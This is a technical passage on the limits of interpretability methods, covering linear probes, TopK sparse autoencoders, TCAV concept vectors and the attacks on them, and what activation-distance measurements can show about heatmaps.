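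A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe decoded two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained random network with about 100 units. With DINOv3, however, random weights gave clearly worse results than trained ones.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the concept. This is one of the limitations that led Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, to call for a more critical use of the method. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes the same limitation but adds that interventions guided by a probe can provide causal evidence. One such intervention, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is to remove from the activations the directions that the probe reads and measure how much the model's performance changes.

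Comparing a probe with an SAE can nevertheless reveal a fault in the SAE. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A probe for the same concept would still respond. Li and colleagues' results would be evidence of a similar fault if the features that disappeared had represented the same broad concept as the probe. The overlap figures alone don't show this, since the lost features could have represented details of the text that did change.

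### A tiny movement across a cutoff

The list of active features can also change when $h$ hardly moves. Suppose $h$ has three entries, which are the scores of the features "business", "retail" and "stock market". A TopK SAE keeps the two highest scores, and a probe outputs "business" if the first entry is above 5.

| | $h$ | Active features | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | (10, 1.00, 0.99) | business, retail | business |
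| After a tiny movement | (10, 0.99, 1.00) | business, stock market | business |
| After a large movement | (10, 6.00, 0.99) | business, retail | business |

In the second row, $h$ has moved by 0.014, or 0.14 per cent of its length, but half of the active features are new. The vector $z$ moves from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), 100 times as far as $h$. In the third row, $h$ has moved by about half its length, yet neither the list nor the probe's answer has changed.

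The abrupt change in the second row comes from the cutoff, much as a ReLU unit near zero can abruptly change a gradient map. An SAE with a plain ReLU has no such jump. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses the fact that, when $\phi$ is a function such as ReLU, the SAE's output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in $h$. In the example, a ReLU SAE would keep all three features and $z$ would move by only 0.014. Its top two features would still change, because choosing the top two imposes another cutoff. Li and colleagues tested SAEs that used JumpReLU or TopK, both of which can produce abrupt changes.

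*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that feature scores were often close together near the cutoff in real TopK SAEs for the language model GPT-2. With $k = 128$, the scores ranked 128th and 129th differed by less than 0.01 in 54 per cent of cases. One rare feature was only 0.022 above the cutoff, and a paraphrase moved it from rank 128 to rank 155. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1 per cent dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it.

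When Huang and colleagues raised $k$, the number of features allowed to be active, from 32 to 128, the average probability that a rare feature remained active after a paraphrase fell from 0.65 to 0.50, even though the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately. A training method that keeps active features ranked above their nearest competitors raised this probability from 0.47 to 0.56 on new texts for GPT-2, but did not help for Gemma-2-9B.

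Crowding at the cutoff can explain only part of the dropout. In one group of features with an average rank of 88, well inside the top 128, 83 per cent still dropped out, so paraphrasing must have changed many scores substantially.

The same is probably true of the one-token attacks. In one financial headline, Li and colleagues moved a feature from 8th place to 3,006th, which is hard to attribute to a near tie. The SAE's weights could turn such a result into a minimum distance. If $W_j$ is the row for feature $j$, a movement $\Delta h$ changes its score by $W_j \cdot \Delta h$, so

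$$\|\Delta h\| \ge \frac{|\text{change in score}|}{\|W_j\|}$$

We can't calculate this distance from a fall in rank without the scores. The attacks of Li and colleagues belong in the right-hand column of the two-by-two table, where the explanation changes. The large falls in rank suggest that they belong in the lower row, where the activations change too, but we would need the distances to be sure.

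### Changing the examples that define a concept

An attacker can also change an explanation produced by TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) without altering the model or the input being explained. TCAV measures how much a human-chosen concept matters to an image classifier.

To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a researcher collects striped images and random images, records their activations $a$ at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images. For a zebra photograph $x$, the sensitivity to stripes is

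$$\nabla_a S_{\text{zebra}}(x) \cdot v$$

This is how fast the zebra score would rise if the photograph's activations moved in the direction of stripes. TCAV therefore combines a probe with a gradient. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the classifier's accuracy, which indicates whether the network encodes the concept, from the sensitivity, which indicates whether the prediction uses it.

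Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the example images by changing each striped image by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, so that its activations moved towards the average for unrelated images. On the network InceptionV1, the average sensitivity of the zebra class to stripes fell from between 0.66 and 0.90 at the four layers tested to between 0.17 and 0.44, whichever layer the attack targeted. Random noise lowered it much less, to between 0.61 and 0.67.

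Brown and Kvinge could also make an irrelevant concept look important. They raised the measured importance of corgis for recognising honeycombs by moving the activations of corgi images towards those of honeycomb patterns. *GCAV* (2025) repeated this kind of attack on GoogLeNet and raised the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity to "dotted" from 0.52 to 0.96. Striped images that Brown and Kvinge had altered for InceptionV1 also misled TCAV on two other architectures, so an attacker may not need the exact model.

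In these attacks, the network's activations on the zebra photographs stay exactly the same. The activations that change are those on the example images, which a researcher may collect once and reuse for years. Brown and Kvinge describe a concept-based explanation as a function of the model, the positive examples, the negative examples and the input to be explained. Measuring activation distance only on the input cannot detect an attack on the examples.

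*Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) points out that the concept vector can depend strongly on the choice of negative examples, which is rather arbitrary. One common method computes the vector by subtracting the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples. Suppose the positive average is (2, 1) and the gradient for a photograph is (1, −1). With a negative average of (0, 1), the concept vector is (2, 0) and the sensitivity is 2. With a negative average of (2, −1), the vector is (0, 2) and the sensitivity is −2. Changing only the negative examples has switched the concept from supporting the class to opposing it.

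Such differences can arise by chance. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that different random samples give different concept vectors and TCAV scores for the same model and concept. The usual score adds to this variation because it counts only whether each sensitivity is positive. When a concept has almost no influence, small fluctuations around zero can reverse the count, and α-TCAV's analysis shows that more examples may not fix this. α-TCAV instead counts a sensitivity near zero as about one half, rather than as zero or one. A cutoff at zero cannot explain Brown and Kvinge's main results, however, because they averaged the sensitivities instead of counting their signs.

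### What each activation measurement supports

The table sets out what a researcher may conclude from four common kinds of activation evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small vector distance at one layer | Any quantity that changes by at most a known, modest multiple of this distance has hardly changed | Whether gradients, TopK lists or other quantities with jumps have changed |
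| Same on/off pattern at every layer | In a ReLU network with the same weights and no max-pooling, the plain gradient is the same | Whether the sizes of activations have changed, and with them any map that uses those sizes |
| Same probe result | The probe still detects one concept at one layer | Whether the rest of the vector has moved, and whether the network uses the concept |
| Restoring clean activations brings back the original map | In that run, the restored activations were enough to undo the change | Whether the original map was accurate, and whether restoration worked through the network's usual mechanism |

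Even a distance of exactly zero between activations at one layer does not show that earlier layers are unchanged. For example, a max-pooling unit outputs 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every later layer then behaves identically. But the gradient passes to the first input in one case and to the second in the other, so the two heatmaps highlight different pixels.

The on/off pattern is less useful for language models such as Gemma2 and Llama3, which use smooth activation functions, so their gradients can change without any unit crossing zero. An SAE's list of active features resembles an on/off pattern, but it covers the SAE's own units, so a change in that list doesn't show that the language model has switched to a different linear region.

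None of these measurements alone can show that a heatmap is right. They describe the network's internal state, or how that state differs between two runs, whereas a heatmap is supposed to show how much each part of the input mattered to the output. If an attack changes neither the activations nor the map, a map that was wrong before the attack is still wrong afterwards. Restoration has the same limit because it is judged against the original map, so a perfect recovery also restores any errors in that map.

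Checking an explanation requires intervening on whatever it presents as important. To test an SAE feature, Barez and colleagues recommend removing it to see whether its concept disappears from the model's responses, activating it alone to see whether the expected behaviour appears, and checking that it has no unrelated effects. Masking parts of the image serves the same purpose for a heatmap.
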